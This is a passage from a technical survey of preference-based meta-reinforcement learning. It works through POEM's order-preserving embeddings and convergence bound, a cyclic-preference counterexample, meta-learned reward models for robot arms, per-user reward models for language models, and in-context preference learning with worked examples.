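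The **preference loss** enforces the order-preserving property. It takes three training tasks $T$, $T_1$ and $T_2$, runs the optimal policies for $T_1$ and $T_2$ on task $T$, and notes which trajectory is better under $T$. The embeddings have to predict this result through the Bradley-Terry formula, with similarities in place of returns:

$$P(T_1 \succ T_2 \mid T) = \frac{e^{S(z_T, z_{T_1})}}{e^{S(z_T, z_{T_1})} + e^{S(z_T, z_{T_2})}}.$$

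Because the true result is certain, the loss reduces to the negative logarithm of the probability the formula assigns to it. For example, with similarities of 2 and 1, the formula gives $T_1$'s policy a 73% chance of being preferred. The loss is 0.31 if that policy is preferred and 1.31 if the other policy is.

As in ANOLE's meta-training, these comparisons need no human labels. With 100 training tasks, running every policy once on every task takes 10,000 runs, and the returns provide labels for 485,100 comparisons between two policies on a third task.

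Some triples can be in the wrong order even when the preference loss is low. The same difficulty arises in ordinal embedding, which places items in space using answers to questions such as "is this item more similar to that one or to the other?". *Estimation of perceptual scales using ordinal embedding* (2019) explains that a perfect placement in a given number of dimensions may not exist, so the aim is to agree with as many answers as possible. *Dimension-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Contrastive Embeddings for Triplets, Terminals & Top-k Nearest Neighbors* (2023) reports that preserving every such comparison among $n$ items takes, in the worst case, a number of dimensions that grows as $n/2$, which would be about 50 for 100 tasks. Target speeds need only one dimension, however many there are, but a family of unrelated manipulation tasks could be much harder to arrange.

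### Choosing two behaviours to compare

On a new task, the agent keeps a set $Z_k$ of candidate embeddings. Any two of them, $z'$ and $z''$, define a possible query, and each of the two answers would leave a different set of candidates:

$$Z^{(1)} = \{z \in Z_k : S(z,z') >_\epsilon S(z,z'')\}, \qquad Z^{(2)} = \{z \in Z_k : S(z,z'') >_\epsilon S(z,z')\}.$$

The agent chooses the pair for which the larger of these sets is as small as possible. It shows the person what the policies for $z'$ and $z''$ do on the new task, and her answer determines which set it keeps.

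This resembles ANOLE's search, but the queries are different. ANOLE's predictor scores individual states and actions, so its queries can compare any two segments in the replay buffer, including behaviour that is not optimal for any task. POEM's similarity score only covers behaviours that are optimal for some task. The person therefore compares two competent attempts, which may be easier to judge, but the agent cannot isolate a detail on which no two candidate policies differ. The agent also needs trajectories from both policies on the new task. It could record these in advance if the dynamics are the same for all tasks, but otherwise it has to act in the new environment before it can query the person.

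ANOLE also counts mismatches, so a candidate can recover from a wrong answer. POEM eliminates candidates, and its only protection against mistakes is the $\epsilon$ in the comparison sign. Xu and Zhu do not define this sign in their conference talk, but their theorem contains $\log\frac{1+2\epsilon}{1-2\epsilon}$, which under the Bradley-Terry formula is the difference in similarity at which the predicted probability of a preference reaches $\tfrac{1}{2}+\epsilon$. This suggests that the agent keeps a candidate after an unfavourable answer if the candidate's predicted difference is smaller than this margin. If the agent instead kept only candidates that favoured the chosen behaviour by more than the margin, it would discard the true task after correct answers to close questions.

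For the runner, suppose there are eight candidate speeds from 0.25 to 3.75 m/s, spaced 0.5 apart, with $S = -|z-z'|$. Without a margin, comparing 1.75 with 2.25 m/s splits the candidates four and four, and so does comparing 0.25 with 3.75. The query rule therefore ranks the two pairs equally, although a person could hardly see the difference between the first two speeds. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the margin is about 0.85. No candidate predicts a difference that large between 1.75 and 2.25, so all eight would survive either answer. Comparing 0.25 with 3.75 leaves five whichever answer is given, so the rule now favours this pair, which is also easier to judge.

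Such a margin protects only against mistakes on close comparisons. If answers are flipped at random, as in Ren and colleagues' main tests, a single flipped answer outside the margin permanently eliminates the true task.

A probability distribution over embeddings would tolerate errors better, because a wrong answer would make the true task less likely without excluding it. *Bayesian Meta-Learning with Expert Feedback for Task-Shift Adaptation through Causal Embeddings* (2026) takes a Bayesian approach to a related problem outside reinforcement learning. An expert says which of two training tasks is more similar to the new one, and the method combines her answers with a prior of $N(0,I)$ to infer the new task's embedding. This requires her to judge task similarity directly, whereas in POEM she only has to say which behaviour she prefers, and similarity is inferred from that preference using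 the order-preserving property.

### The convergence theorem

Xu and Zhu prove that the search closes in on the new task under four assumptions and further "mild conditions" on the maps $f_r$ and $f_\pi$.

The first premise is that embeddings of tasks from the family follow the standard normal distribution $N(0,I)$, so the agent can start from this distribution without knowing anything about the new task.

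Second, $f_r$ and $f_\pi$ must make the order-preserving property hold. The runner example shows why a map is needed in addition to $z$. Suppose all target speeds between 0 and 4 m/s are equally likely, and each speed's embedding is the point with the same percentile in the standard normal distribution. Speeds of 2, 3 and 3.9 m/s then have embeddings of 0, 0.67 and 1.96. A person whose target is 3 m/s prefers 3.9 to 2, because 3.9 is 0.9 away from the target and 2 is 1 away. But the embedding of 3 is 0.67 away from that of 2 and 1.29 away from that of 3.9, so distance between embeddings predicts the wrong preference. A map that converts each embedding back into a speed before comparing them restores the correct order.

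The third premise is that the policy decoder produces the optimal policy for every task, including the new one. In practice, meta-training only approximates this. Asking more questions cannot fix a poor decoder, because the answers only improve the choice of embedding.

The last premise is that the oracle's error on the new task is at most $\epsilon$. If the reading of the margin above is right, this limits how clear a comparison the oracle can get wrong, not the share of its answers that are wrong.

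Let $p_0$ be the starting probability density at the new task's true embedding, and $p_k$ the density there after $k$ answers. The theorem states that

$$p_k \ge \frac{p_0}{C_1 \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k + C_2 \log\frac{1+2\epsilon}{1-2\epsilon}},$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. Without errors the second term vanishes, and each answer doubles the guaranteed density. With errors, the first term still shrinks but the second does not, so the guarantee levels off. For illustration, the table sets both constants to 1 and shows the guaranteed density as a multiple of the starting density.

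| Answers | No error | $\epsilon = 0.05$ | $\epsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 5.0 | 2.5 |

The values depend on the constants, but for any fixed positive $C_2$ the guarantee has a ceiling when $\epsilon > 0$. The search may do better than the bound, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that more questions will overcome the oracle's errors.

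Even the increase in the column without errors is less impressive than it looks, because it is an increase in density rather than probability. If the embedding has five dimensions, narrowing the range of each coordinate to a quarter of its original width would raise the density 1,024-fold.

For $\epsilon = 0$, Xu and Zhu also conclude that the remaining candidates converge to the true embedding, but the rise in density alone doesn't imply this. Suppose the new task is to reach a point on a field, and all the questions concern its east-west position. The remaining candidates would form an ever thinner strip running north to south. The density at the true goal would keep rising, although the agent would learn nothing about how far north to go. The query rule is based on candidate counts, regardless of the direction in which a question divides the candidates, so the proof of convergence has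 to exclude such cases in some other way, perhaps through the conditions on the maps.

### Three tasks in a cycle

The second premise is the hardest to satisfy, because some families of tasks have no order-preserving space if similarity is symmetric ($S(z,z') = S(z',z)$).

Consider a robot that puts a parcel on a circular conveyor belt with three stations. The belt runs from $A$ to $C$ to $B$ and back to $A$, and takes a minute between stations. In task $A$, the person waits at station $A$, and the reward is minus the number of minutes until the parcel first gets there. Tasks $B$ and $C$ are the same for the other two stations. The optimal behaviour in each task is to put the parcel down at the person's station.

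A parcel left at $B$ reaches $A$ in one minute, while a parcel left at $C$ takes two. The person at $A$ therefore prefers $B$'s behaviour to $C$'s. By the same reasoning, the person at $B$ prefers $C$'s behaviour to $A$'s, and the person at $C$ prefers $A$'s to $B$'s. An order-preserving space would have to satisfy

$$S(z_A,z_B) > S(z_A,z_C), \quad S(z_B,z_C) > S(z_B,z_A), \quad S(z_C,z_A) > S(z_C,z_B).$$

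If $S$ is symmetric, these combine into

$$S(z_A,z_B) > S(z_A,z_C) > S(z_B,z_C) > S(z_A,z_B),$$

which is impossible. Adding dimensions or training for longer cannot help. Distance and cosine similarity are both symmetric, so neither can work here.

Each person in this example ranks all three behaviours in a consistent order, so an ordinary reward function can describe each person's preferences. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang et al., 2025) uses a preference model for language models to address a different problem, cycles within a single set of preferences. In such a cycle, one response is preferred to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first, which no Bradley-Terry reward model can represent.

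The conveyor tasks are no longer a problem if each task has one vector for what it rewards and another for its optimal behaviour. For example, the behaviour vectors of $A$, $B$ and $C$ can lie on a unit circle at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, with each task's reward vector rotated a further 30 degrees from its behaviour vector. Let $S$ be the dot product of one task's reward vector with any task's behaviour vector. Task $A$ then scores its own behaviour 0.87, $B$'s 0 and $C$'s −0.87, which is the correct order and, like the waiting times, has equal steps. The other two tasks give the same three scores, with the stations in the correct order. Two dimensions are enough, but $S(z_A,z_B)$ no longer equals $S(z_B,z_A)$.

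This construction extends to any family with finitely many states and actions and shared dynamics. Let $d_B(s,a)$ be the expected number of times that $\pi_B$ takes action $a$ in state $s$ during an episode. The return of $B$'s behaviour on task $A$ is

$$J_A(\pi_B) = \sum_{s,a} R_A(s,a)\, d_B(s,a).$$

This is also a dot product of a vector that depends only on $A$'s rewards and one that depends only on $B$'s behaviour. Using it as the similarity preserves the order of expected returns by definition. But the vectors may need as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs, which is far too many for a robot.

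Xu and Zhu said in their talk that they had proved an order-preserving encoder exists, but they presented neither the proof nor a formula for $S$. The conveyor example implies that either $S$ is asymmetric or the proof needs conditions that exclude cycles. The separate maps $f_r$ and $f_\pi$ suggest that $S$ is asymmetric, since $f_r(z)$ could describe what a task rewards and $f_\pi(z)$ how its optimal policy behaves. If so, the existence result is plausible, and the remaining question is how well a short learned embedding approximates the exact dot product.

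Researchers in computer vision have also moved away from symmetric similarity between tasks. *TASK2BOX* models asymmetric relationships by representing tasks as boxes instead of points, since one box can contain another without being contained by it.

### Three locomotion families and a robot arm

Xu and Zhu tested POEM on four families of tasks, with up to ten preference queries for each new task. HalfCheetah-Vel and Ant-Vel vary the target speed, and Humanoid-Dir-2D varies the direction a simulated humanoid has to run. The fourth family is ML10, a Meta-World benchmark. Meta-training took up to three million time steps for Ant-Vel and up to one million for each of the others.

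Their abstract reports "substantial improvement over baseline methods" but names no baselines. In a summary for general readers, Xu and Zhu more cautiously describe the results as equal to or better than those of existing methods, with much less human input. The talk plots average reward on the test tasks, but none of these sources gives exact scores. They support the claim that POEM is competitive when given ten queries or fewer, but they are not enough to estimate its lead over ANOLE.

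The choice of tasks also limits what can be learned from the results about the order-preserving property. For target speeds, a symmetric similarity predicts preferences perfectly, as the runner example shows. The same is true for directions if the reward is the robot's speed in the target direction and its top speed is the same in every direction. A humanoid that should run north then scores in proportion to the cosine of the angle between north and the direction it takes, and this angle stays the same if the two directions are swapped. Cycles cannot occur in these three families.

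ML10 is the harder test because its tasks involve different objects and skills. There, the preference loss relies on comparisons such as whether a drawer-closing policy is better at opening a window than a puck-pushing policy. A simulator can always compare the two returns, since the reward may give partial credit for moving the arm closer to the window, but a person may see only two failures and have no reason to prefer either.

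## Adapting a reward model first and training the policy afterwards

ANOLE and POEM need a policy that can already perform the new task once it receives the right embedding. Meta-training can produce such a policy for a family of running speeds, but this is much harder for a family that includes doors, drawers and blocks. Hejna and Sadigh's method doesn't need such a policy, because the agent learns the behaviour by ordinary reinforcement learning on the rewards from a pre-trained reward model, which is adjusted to the person's answers for each new task.

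Hejna and Sadigh's main argument is that learning a reward model from comparisons is supervised learning, where every answer is a correct label and gradient descent works well. Updating a policy's weights directly means using the same few answers in reinforcement learning, where the data change as the policy changes and the critic learns partly from its own estimates. They therefore expect direct adaptation to need more queries. This is a good argument against applying MAML to a policy, but it doesn't apply to ANOLE, which changes no weights and only chooses among embeddings.

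They also expect rewards to overlap between tasks, as skills do. A reward model trained on opening windows and drawers should already reward a robot arm for reaching a door handle.

### Pre-training on old comparisons

Each earlier task $i$ supplies a set of labelled comparisons. Hejna and Sadigh produced the labels from true returns, as in ANOLE's meta-training. If there is only a trained policy for each task, they suggest labelling behaviour from task $i$'s own policy as preferable to behaviour from any other task's policy.

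Let ψ be the weights of the reward model and $L(\psi; D)$ its cross-entropy loss on a set of comparisons $D$ under the Bradley-Terry model. Pre-training is MAML with this loss in place of the negative return. The inner update uses one set of comparisons from each task, $D_i$, and the outer update uses another, $D_i'$:

$$\psi_i' = \psi - \alpha \nabla_\psi L(\psi; D_i), \qquad \psi \leftarrow \psi - \beta \nabla_\psi \sum_i L(\psi_i'; D_i').$$

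In the experiments, both sets hold 32 comparisons, and the inner step sizes are learned along with the weights.

A reward with only two features shows what one inner step does. Suppose that a robot arm has to slide a window, and that the model looks at how much closer the gripper gets to the handle and how far the window moves to the left. Let $F(\sigma)$ be the two features summed over a segment, and let the model's total reward for the segment be $w \cdot F(\sigma)$. If the person prefers $\sigma_1$ to $\sigma_2$, and $d = F(\sigma_1) - F(\sigma_2)$, the model gave her answer the probability

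$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot d}}.$$

The loss is $-\log P$, its gradient is $-(1-P)\,d$, and the inner step is therefore

$$w' = w + \alpha (1-P)\, d.$$

The weights move towards the features of the preferred segment, and they move further if the answer was unexpected.

Suppose half the earlier tasks were about sliding windows to the left and half about sliding them to the right. All of them required the gripper to reach the handle, so pre-training might produce the starting weights $w = (1, 0)$. In the new task, the person wants the window to move left. She compares two segments in which the gripper approaches the handle equally well but the window moves in opposite directions, with features $(2, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$. She prefers the first. Then $d = (0, 2)$ and $P = 0.5$, because the model had no opinion about direction. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the new weights are

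$$w' = (1, 0) + 0.5 \times 0.5 \times (0, 2) = (1, 0.5),$$

and the model now gives her answer a probability of 73%.

The same step from untrained weights of $(0, 0)$ leads to $(0, 0.5)$. This model also predicts her answer with 73% probability, but it gives no reward for approaching the handle. An arm trained on it would receive no guidance until it bumped into the window by chance. She would have to answer more questions to teach the model to reward approaching the handle.

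### Asking questions while the policy learns

On a new task, the policy starts from random weights and trains with soft actor-critic. At fixed intervals, training pauses to collect preferences between pairs of examples of the agent's recent behaviour. The first batch of pairs is random. For later batches, the method draws ten times as many pairs as it needs and keeps those on which an ensemble of three reward models disagrees most, measured by the standard deviation of their predicted preference probabilities.

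Disagreement between the models is different from uncertainty within each one. If the three models predict 90%, 50% and 10%, the standard deviation is 0.33, and an answer will show that at least one of them is wrong. If all three predict 50%, the standard deviation is zero, although each prediction is as uncertain as possible. The two segments may be equally good, in which case the models would learn nothing from an answer.

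After each batch, the agent resets the reward model to its pre-trained weights and adapts it again to all the answers received so far. It takes up to 40 gradient steps, stopping once the model's predictions match 95% of the answers. If 40 steps are not enough, it continues with Adam, a standard optimiser. As in PEBBLE, the agent recomputes the rewards in the policy's stored experience whenever the model changes.

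The reward model is reset because answers arrive over time. Early answers compare clumsy movements, and a model that has adapted to them may be far from the weights that MAML trained for fast adaptation. Returning to those weights gives early and late answers the same influence.

### Six new tasks with a twentieth of the answers

The main experiment used ten Meta-World tasks for pre-training and six others for testing. A simulated oracle answered the agent's questions. On each test task, Hejna and Sadigh gave their method a twentieth of the largest number of answers used with PEBBLE, and they repeated every run with five random seeds. The agent asked one batch of questions every 5,000 environment steps. The table shows the number of answers and how far policy training had progressed when the last batch arrived.

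| New task | Answers | Answers per batch | Steps until the last batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window Close, Door Close | 200 | 8 | 125,000 |
| Door Unlock, Button Press | 500 | 8 | about 315,000 |
| Drawer Open | 1,000 | 10 | 500,000 |
| Sweep Into | 2,500 | 20 | 625,000 |

The method solved almost all the tasks with a success rate near 100%. On every task except Button Press, it eventually performed as well as soft actor-critic trained on the true reward. PEBBLE learned nothing useful from the same number of answers, and needed 20 times as many to perform comparably. On three of the six tasks, Hejna and Sadigh could halve the number of answers their method used with almost no loss in performance. Choosing questions by disagreement clearly helped on Drawer Open, but on some tasks random questions worked just as well.

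"Few-shot" describes only the number of answers, since this method still trains a new policy for hundreds of thousands of steps on each task. ANOLE, by contrast, adapts without acting in the environment. The person also has to stay available during training, because the 1,000 answers for the drawer task are collected in 100 batches of ten. At three to five seconds per answer, the judging takes 50 to 83 minutes in total.

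On the half-cheetah, the method needed about 100 answers to learn an unseen target speed after pre-training on ten other speeds, while PEBBLE was still far from learning it after 1,000. ANOLE needs only ten answers on the same kind of task because its policy can already run, so it does not need a reward model accurate enough to train a policy to run.

The "Init" ablation starts from the same pre-trained weights but never resets them. It generally did better than PEBBLE and worse than the full method, which suggests that the reset helps. However, Init also updates the model with Adam from the start instead of MAML's learned step sizes, so the reset may not account for the whole difference. On the half-cheetah, Init and the full method performed similarly, though Init's final performance was slightly worse under two of three question schedules.

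### A real robot arm

Hejna and Sadigh also tested the method on a Franka Panda arm. The arm had to reach a point in space or push a block to a point on a table, and comparisons were its only information about where that point was. Pre-training, questions and policy training all took place in simulation. A program answered the questions, 200 for reaching and 2,000 for pushing. The trained policies then ran on the real arm. The table gives the average final distance from the goal, in centimetres, for two unseen goals per task.

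| Task and goal | Adapted reward model | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching, first goal | 6.1 | 10.5 |
| Reaching, second goal | 5.6 | 12.9 |
| Pushing, first goal | 18.8 | 28.0 |
| Pushing, second goal | 5.6 | 17.3 |

On real hardware, the adapted reward model still did better than PEBBLE for all four goals, but none of its average errors was within the limits Hejna and Sadigh set for success, 2.5 cm for reaching and 5 cm for pushing. Results for the first pushing goal also varied widely, with an average error of 18.8 cm and a spread of 17.5 cm. Some of the error comes from the move to real hardware. For example, Hejna and Sadigh suspect that the cameras tracked the block better on the side of the table with the second goal. The test provides little evidence about human feedback because no person answered any of the questions, although in separate experiments people trained simulated robots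 with up to 100 answers.

### Meta-learning or simply more data

The comparison with PEBBLE cannot show that MAML was necessary. PEBBLE starts each task with no data from other tasks, while the pre-trained reward model was trained on ten tasks in 25 variations each, with 6,000 labelled comparisons per variation, or 1.5 million labels in total. Any sensible use of that much data would probably reduce the number of new answers needed. Init cannot show that MAML was necessary either, because it starts from the weights that MAML produced. The missing baseline is plain pre-training, which fits one reward model to all the old comparisons together and then fine-tunes it on the new ones.

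The window example shows how the two could differ. Plain pre-training would also reach the starting weights $(1, 0)$, since left and right were equally common. Suppose the model is a network that multiplies the sliding feature by a factor $c$ before applying its weight. While that weight is zero, $c$ has no effect on any prediction, so plain pre-training leaves it unchanged. MAML does change it, because $c$ affects the model's predictions after it learns from an answer. One inner step changes the reward for sliding from zero to $0.5c^2$. With $c = 1$ this is 0.5, as before, but with $c = 2$ it is 2, and the model gives the person's answer a probability of 98% instead of 73%. MAML can therefore make a model more responsive to the features that vary between tasks.

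It is less clear whether this matters in practice, since a model with ordinary pre-training can make up for a weak response by taking more steps. Hejna and Sadigh allow up to 40 steps per adaptation, so a well-prepared first step contributes less.

In reinforcement learning, the evidence favours fine-tuning over meta-learning, which is more complex. Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, trained one policy on many tasks at once, fine-tuned it on new ones, and compared it with three meta-learning algorithms, which were PEARL, a recurrent network called RL², and Reptile, a simplified relative of MAML. Fine-tuning performed best on unseen levels of the video game Coinrun. On five unseen tasks with a simulated robot arm, it matched Reptile and clearly beat PEARL. On five unseen Atari games, no form of pre-training had a consistent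 advantage over learning from scratch.

Mandi and colleagues argue that meta-reinforcement learning looked better in earlier work because researchers tested it on variations of one task, such as running in different directions, instead of on distinct tasks. But simple methods have also done well on the usual benchmarks. *Modeling and Optimization Trade-off in Meta-learning* (2020) compares MAML with a method that optimises average performance across the training tasks without accounting for later adaptation. The simpler method was competitive with MAML and often better, especially with fewer environment steps. The proposed explanation is that MAML's objective describes the problem more accurately but is harder to optimise, and with little data this difficulty can cancel the benefit of the added accuracy.

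All these experiments adapted policies using observed rewards, often over many steps (two million per level in Coinrun). Mandi and colleagues also assume that a single observation reveals which task the agent faces, but in preference-based adaptation the scene may look the same whether the person wants the window open or closed. The results of these experiments are therefore a reason to ask for the missing baseline, but we cannot use them to predict how it would perform.

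Supervised learning is closer to reward modelling. *Is Pre-Training Truly Better than Meta-Learning?* (Miranda, Yu and colleagues, 2023) compared MAML with plain pre-training on 21 benchmarks, mostly for classifying images from a few examples, using the same network and optimiser for both. On average, pre-training was slightly better when a benchmark's tasks were similar and MAML was slightly better when they were diverse, in both cases by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The gap could be much larger on individual datasets, with pre-training ahead by up to 1.3 standard deviations on photographs of textures and MAML ahead by 1.0 on photographs of birds. Neither method seems to be better in general, so the only way to find out which works better for a family of robot tasks is to run both.

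### Treating each user as a task

*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests preference reward models themselves, in the setting of language models, and treats each user as a task. Each comparison consists of a prompt and two responses. After seeing only a few of a user's earlier choices, the reward model has to predict which response that user prefers.

Their method, Meta Reward Modeling, has almost the same form as the window example. It combines $K$ learned reward functions $\phi_k$, which all users share, using weights that belong to one user:

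$$r_u(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\, \phi_k(x, y),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ a response. In the main experiments, $K$ is 2. For a new user, one gradient step on her answers adjusts the two weights and leaves everything else alone. The outer update trains both the starting weights and the shared functions. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number never changes which response scores higher, so as far as rankings are concerned, users differ only in the direction of a two-dimensional vector. Larger values of $K$ brought no noticeable improvement.

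The outer update also pays more attention to users whose preferences the model predicts badly. It multiplies each user's loss $L_u$ by

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(L_u - \tau)/\gamma}},$$

where τ is a threshold that separates the harder half of the users in a batch from the easier half, and γ is 0.5. A user whose loss equals the threshold gets a factor of 0.5, and one whose loss is 0.5 higher gets 0.73.

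Cai and colleagues used two datasets. PRISM has 1,287 users with about six conversations each, and Reddit TLDR has 40 users who compared summaries of posts. They held half of the users out of meta-training to serve as new users. The table gives the percentage of these new users' preferences that each model predicted correctly, averaged over 20 random splits. LoRe, an earlier method, also combines shared reward functions but fits each user's weights without meta-learning. The last two columns differ in how many comparisons each training user contributed.

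| Reward model | PRISM | Reddit TLDR, 100 | Reddit TLDR, 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for all users | 64.2 | 67.8 | 68.2 |
| LoRe | 63.1 | 68.6 | 68.8 |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 64.9 | 69.0 | 69.5 |

These figures are for the version built on the same language-model features as most of the baselines. A version with newer features scored 65.2, 69.6 and 69.8, and Cai and colleagues report statistically significant gains only for this version. When the features are the same, the advantage over a single model that ignores individual differences is between 0.7 and 1.3 percentage points.

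The ablations on PRISM give the most direct evidence on meta-learning. When the weights were trained separately for each user, without meta-learning, accuracy on new users fell from 64.9% to 63.1%, below the single model for everyone. So meta-learning helped, largely by keeping a few answers from making the model worse. In another variant, MAML adapted a whole network instead of two weights, which is close to what Hejna and Sadigh do. This variant reached 63.8%, no better than the single model. For users whose tastes mostly overlap, restricting what the answers can change seems to matter about as much as learning a good starting point. Cai and colleagues did not test the single model with a little fine-tuning for each user, so the comparison again lacks plain pre-training.

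Even with meta-learning, accuracy averaged 37.9% for the tenth of new users with the worst results, whereas guessing would give 50%. Each user has only about three test conversations, so part of this shortfall is due to chance. Cai and colleagues also did not train a language model on the personalised rewards, so their experiments cover only the first half of the approach, adapting the reward model.

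### Transferring preferences without new answers

The 1.5 million labels used for pre-training on Meta-World required no human labour because a program generated them from known rewards. If people had to provide them, the method would save labour overall only after almost 100 new tasks, since it saved an average of about 15,500 labels per task across the six test tasks. *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reduces the requirement to 100 human labels for each of two or three earlier tasks, and uses none for the new task.

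PrefO2O first trains three networks on the earlier tasks. The first is an encoder that turns each segment into a vector. It has a separate input layer for each task, so robots with different joints and sensors can share the rest of the encoder. The second is a reward model that scores these vectors. Wang and colleagues call it the meta reward model, although they train it jointly on all the labels without MAML's inner loop. The third is a variational autoencoder, which compresses the difference between two segments' vectors into a short random vector and then tries to reconstruct the difference. Additional losses train the autoencoder so that this short vector predicts which segment the person preferred and has a similar distribution in every task. The short vector should therefore capture what makes one behaviour better than another, such as a more direct approach to the object, but not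 which task the behaviour came from.

On the new task, the agent compresses pairs of its own segments in the same way and matches them with labelled pairs from the earlier tasks. The matching uses optimal transport, a mathematical method for finding the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. The version used here compares distances within each set, so two pairs correspond if they occupy similar positions among their neighbours. Let $T_{ij}$ be the strength of the match between old pair $i$ and new pair $j$, and let $y_i$ be the old label. The new pair gets its label by a weighted vote:

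$$p_j(y) = \frac{\sum_i T_{ij}\, \mathbf{1}[y_i = y]}{\sum_i T_{ij}}.$$

The method gives each new pair the label with the most votes and weights that label in training by its share of the vote. The autoencoder's reconstruction error reduces this weight further if the pair is unlike anything in the earlier tasks. For example, a label with 70% of the vote has a weight of 0.7, but if the reconstruction error equals the average for the old pairs, the method multiplies this weight by $e^{-1}$, which gives 0.26. The agent then fine-tunes the reward model on these artificial labels while soft actor-critic trains the policy, as in PEBBLE.

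Wang and colleagues report that PrefO2O matched or exceeded PEBBLE trained with labels from the true reward on tasks from Meta-World, a simulated walker and the manipulation benchmark Robosuite. Performance fell by 5 to 15 percentage points when the earlier tasks used a different robot. On a real Kinova arm, PrefO2O stacked cubes in 7 of 10 trials and moved objects into a container in 6 of 10. An earlier transfer method, also called PEARL, succeeded in 2 trials at stacking and 1 at moving objects. Without the transferred reward model, the agent learned more slowly at first but caught up on several tasks, so transferring the model mainly speeds up early learning.

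Hejna and Sadigh's method did poorly in the same experiments, even though it received 100 human answers on each new task. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of data from earlier tasks. They say the original method relied on roughly 10,000 labels, but the true figure is 1.5 million, which makes their explanation more convincing. With three earlier tasks, the reward model had 300 labels for pre-training, while the original experiments used 5,000 times as many.

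PrefO2O can work without new answers only if the environment itself reveals the task. If one person wants a half-open window closed and another wants it fully open, the agent receives the same data in both cases, so it cannot satisfy both. In most of the test tasks, the scene makes the goal clearer. For example, if a drawer starts open, the task is probably to close it. For the walker, the earlier tasks were standing and running, and the new task, walking, lies between them. In the families of running speeds and directions that Ren and colleagues used, nothing in the environment distinguishes one task from another, so some answers are necessary. The transferred reward model could be a good starting point for learning from them, but Wang and colleagues tested PrefO2O only without new answers.

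## Giving the comparisons to a sequence model as context

Hejna and Sadigh's agent still has to train for hundreds of thousands of steps on every new task. In-context reinforcement learning, which Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025) review in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, avoids this training by supplying data about the task as context.

Dong and colleagues put comparisons instead of rewards into the context, and the learner receives no rewards during meta-training either. They call this setting in-context preference-based reinforcement learning (ICPRL). An earlier paper on language models, *Personalized Adaptation via In-Context Preference Learning*, takes a similar approach. It trains a single policy offline on histories of feedback, and the policy then adapts to each user through its context.

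### Why predicting actions leads to adaptation

Dong and colleagues start from the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced. Let $D$ be the context, $s$ a state and $\pi_\theta(a|s,D)$ the transformer's probability of taking action $a$. For each training task $i$, DPT needs a context $D_i$, a state $s_i$ and the optimal action $a_i^*$ in that state. Training maximises

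$$\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(a_i^* \mid s_i, D_i).$$

This is ordinary classification, with the optimal action as the correct class. The transformer can only predict well if it works out from the context which task it faces. When the context leaves several tasks possible, the best prediction is a weighted average of their optimal actions:

$$\pi_\theta(a|s,D) = \sum_{\mathcal{T}} p(\mathcal{T}|D)\, \pi^*_{\mathcal{T}}(a|s).$$

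Drawing an action from this average has the same effect as guessing a task from the current belief and taking the optimal action for it. PEARL also acts on guesses but keeps each one for a whole episode, whereas a transformer with a fixed context makes a new guess at every step. If the goal is equally likely to be at either end of a corridor, the transformer is equally likely to go left or right in every cell between the ends, so it wanders. The context therefore has to identify the task fairly conclusively.

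Dong and colleagues' simplest method, DP²T, keeps this objective and replaces the rewards in the context with preferences. It still needs optimal actions in meta-training, which the original DPT paper lists as a limitation. In practice those actions come from a policy that has already learned the task from rewards, so DP²T still depends on rewards indirectly. Dong and colleagues present it as a test of whether preferences contain enough information about a task.

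### Judging single actions or whole trajectories

The context can hold two kinds of preference. DarkRoom, one of the test environments, shows how much they differ. An agent moves on a 10 × 10 grid towards a goal it cannot see. At each of 100 steps, it can move to a neighbouring cell or stay put, and it earns a reward only for steps at the goal.

With step-wise preferences, the context records one run. For each state, it includes two proposed actions and a label for the better one, which the agent then carries out. A run of 100 steps therefore contains 100 labels. With trajectory-level preferences, the context is two complete trajectories and a single label.

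A single label carries at most one bit, while identifying one of 100 equally likely cells takes about 6.6 bits. Together, step-wise labels can easily provide that much information. If left is better than right, the goal is further left, and the same reasoning applies to up and down. Labels from many different cells in a run can locate the goal even if some of the labels are wrong.

The simulated oracle judges actions by their optimal advantage,

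$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s),$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ now and acting optimally afterwards, and $V^*(s)$ is the return from acting optimally throughout. The advantage is zero for the best action and negative for any other. The oracle's labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, with advantages in place of summed rewards.

In DarkRoom, an agent that steps away from the goal instead of towards it usually spends two fewer steps at the goal, so the label is right 88% of the time. This assumes that the agent can stay at the goal and keep collecting rewards. Dong and colleagues write that an episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, but one of their example pairs has 68 and 71 steps at the goal. If episodes did end on arrival, nearly every route would have the same return and most step-wise labels would be random.

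Trajectory-level labels follow the same model, applied to total returns. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes such comparisons as weaker feedback than a total reward for each trajectory, because they only give information about the difference between two totals. Even a known total would not show which steps the reward came from.

### Training the policy directly on step-wise preferences

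In-Context Preference Optimization (ICPO) learns from step-wise preferences without optimal actions. It combines fitting a score for every action and training a policy on those scores into one step, using the idea behind direct preference optimisation, a method for training language models.

Fix a state and a context, and let $A(a)$ be the unknown score of action $a$. A good policy π should choose high-scoring actions without straying too far from a reference policy $\pi_0$, so it should maximise

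$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[A(a)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where β > 0 sets the price of straying. Writing out the KL divergence and collecting terms gives

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\, e^{A(a)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_a \pi_0(a)\, e^{A(a)/\beta}.$$

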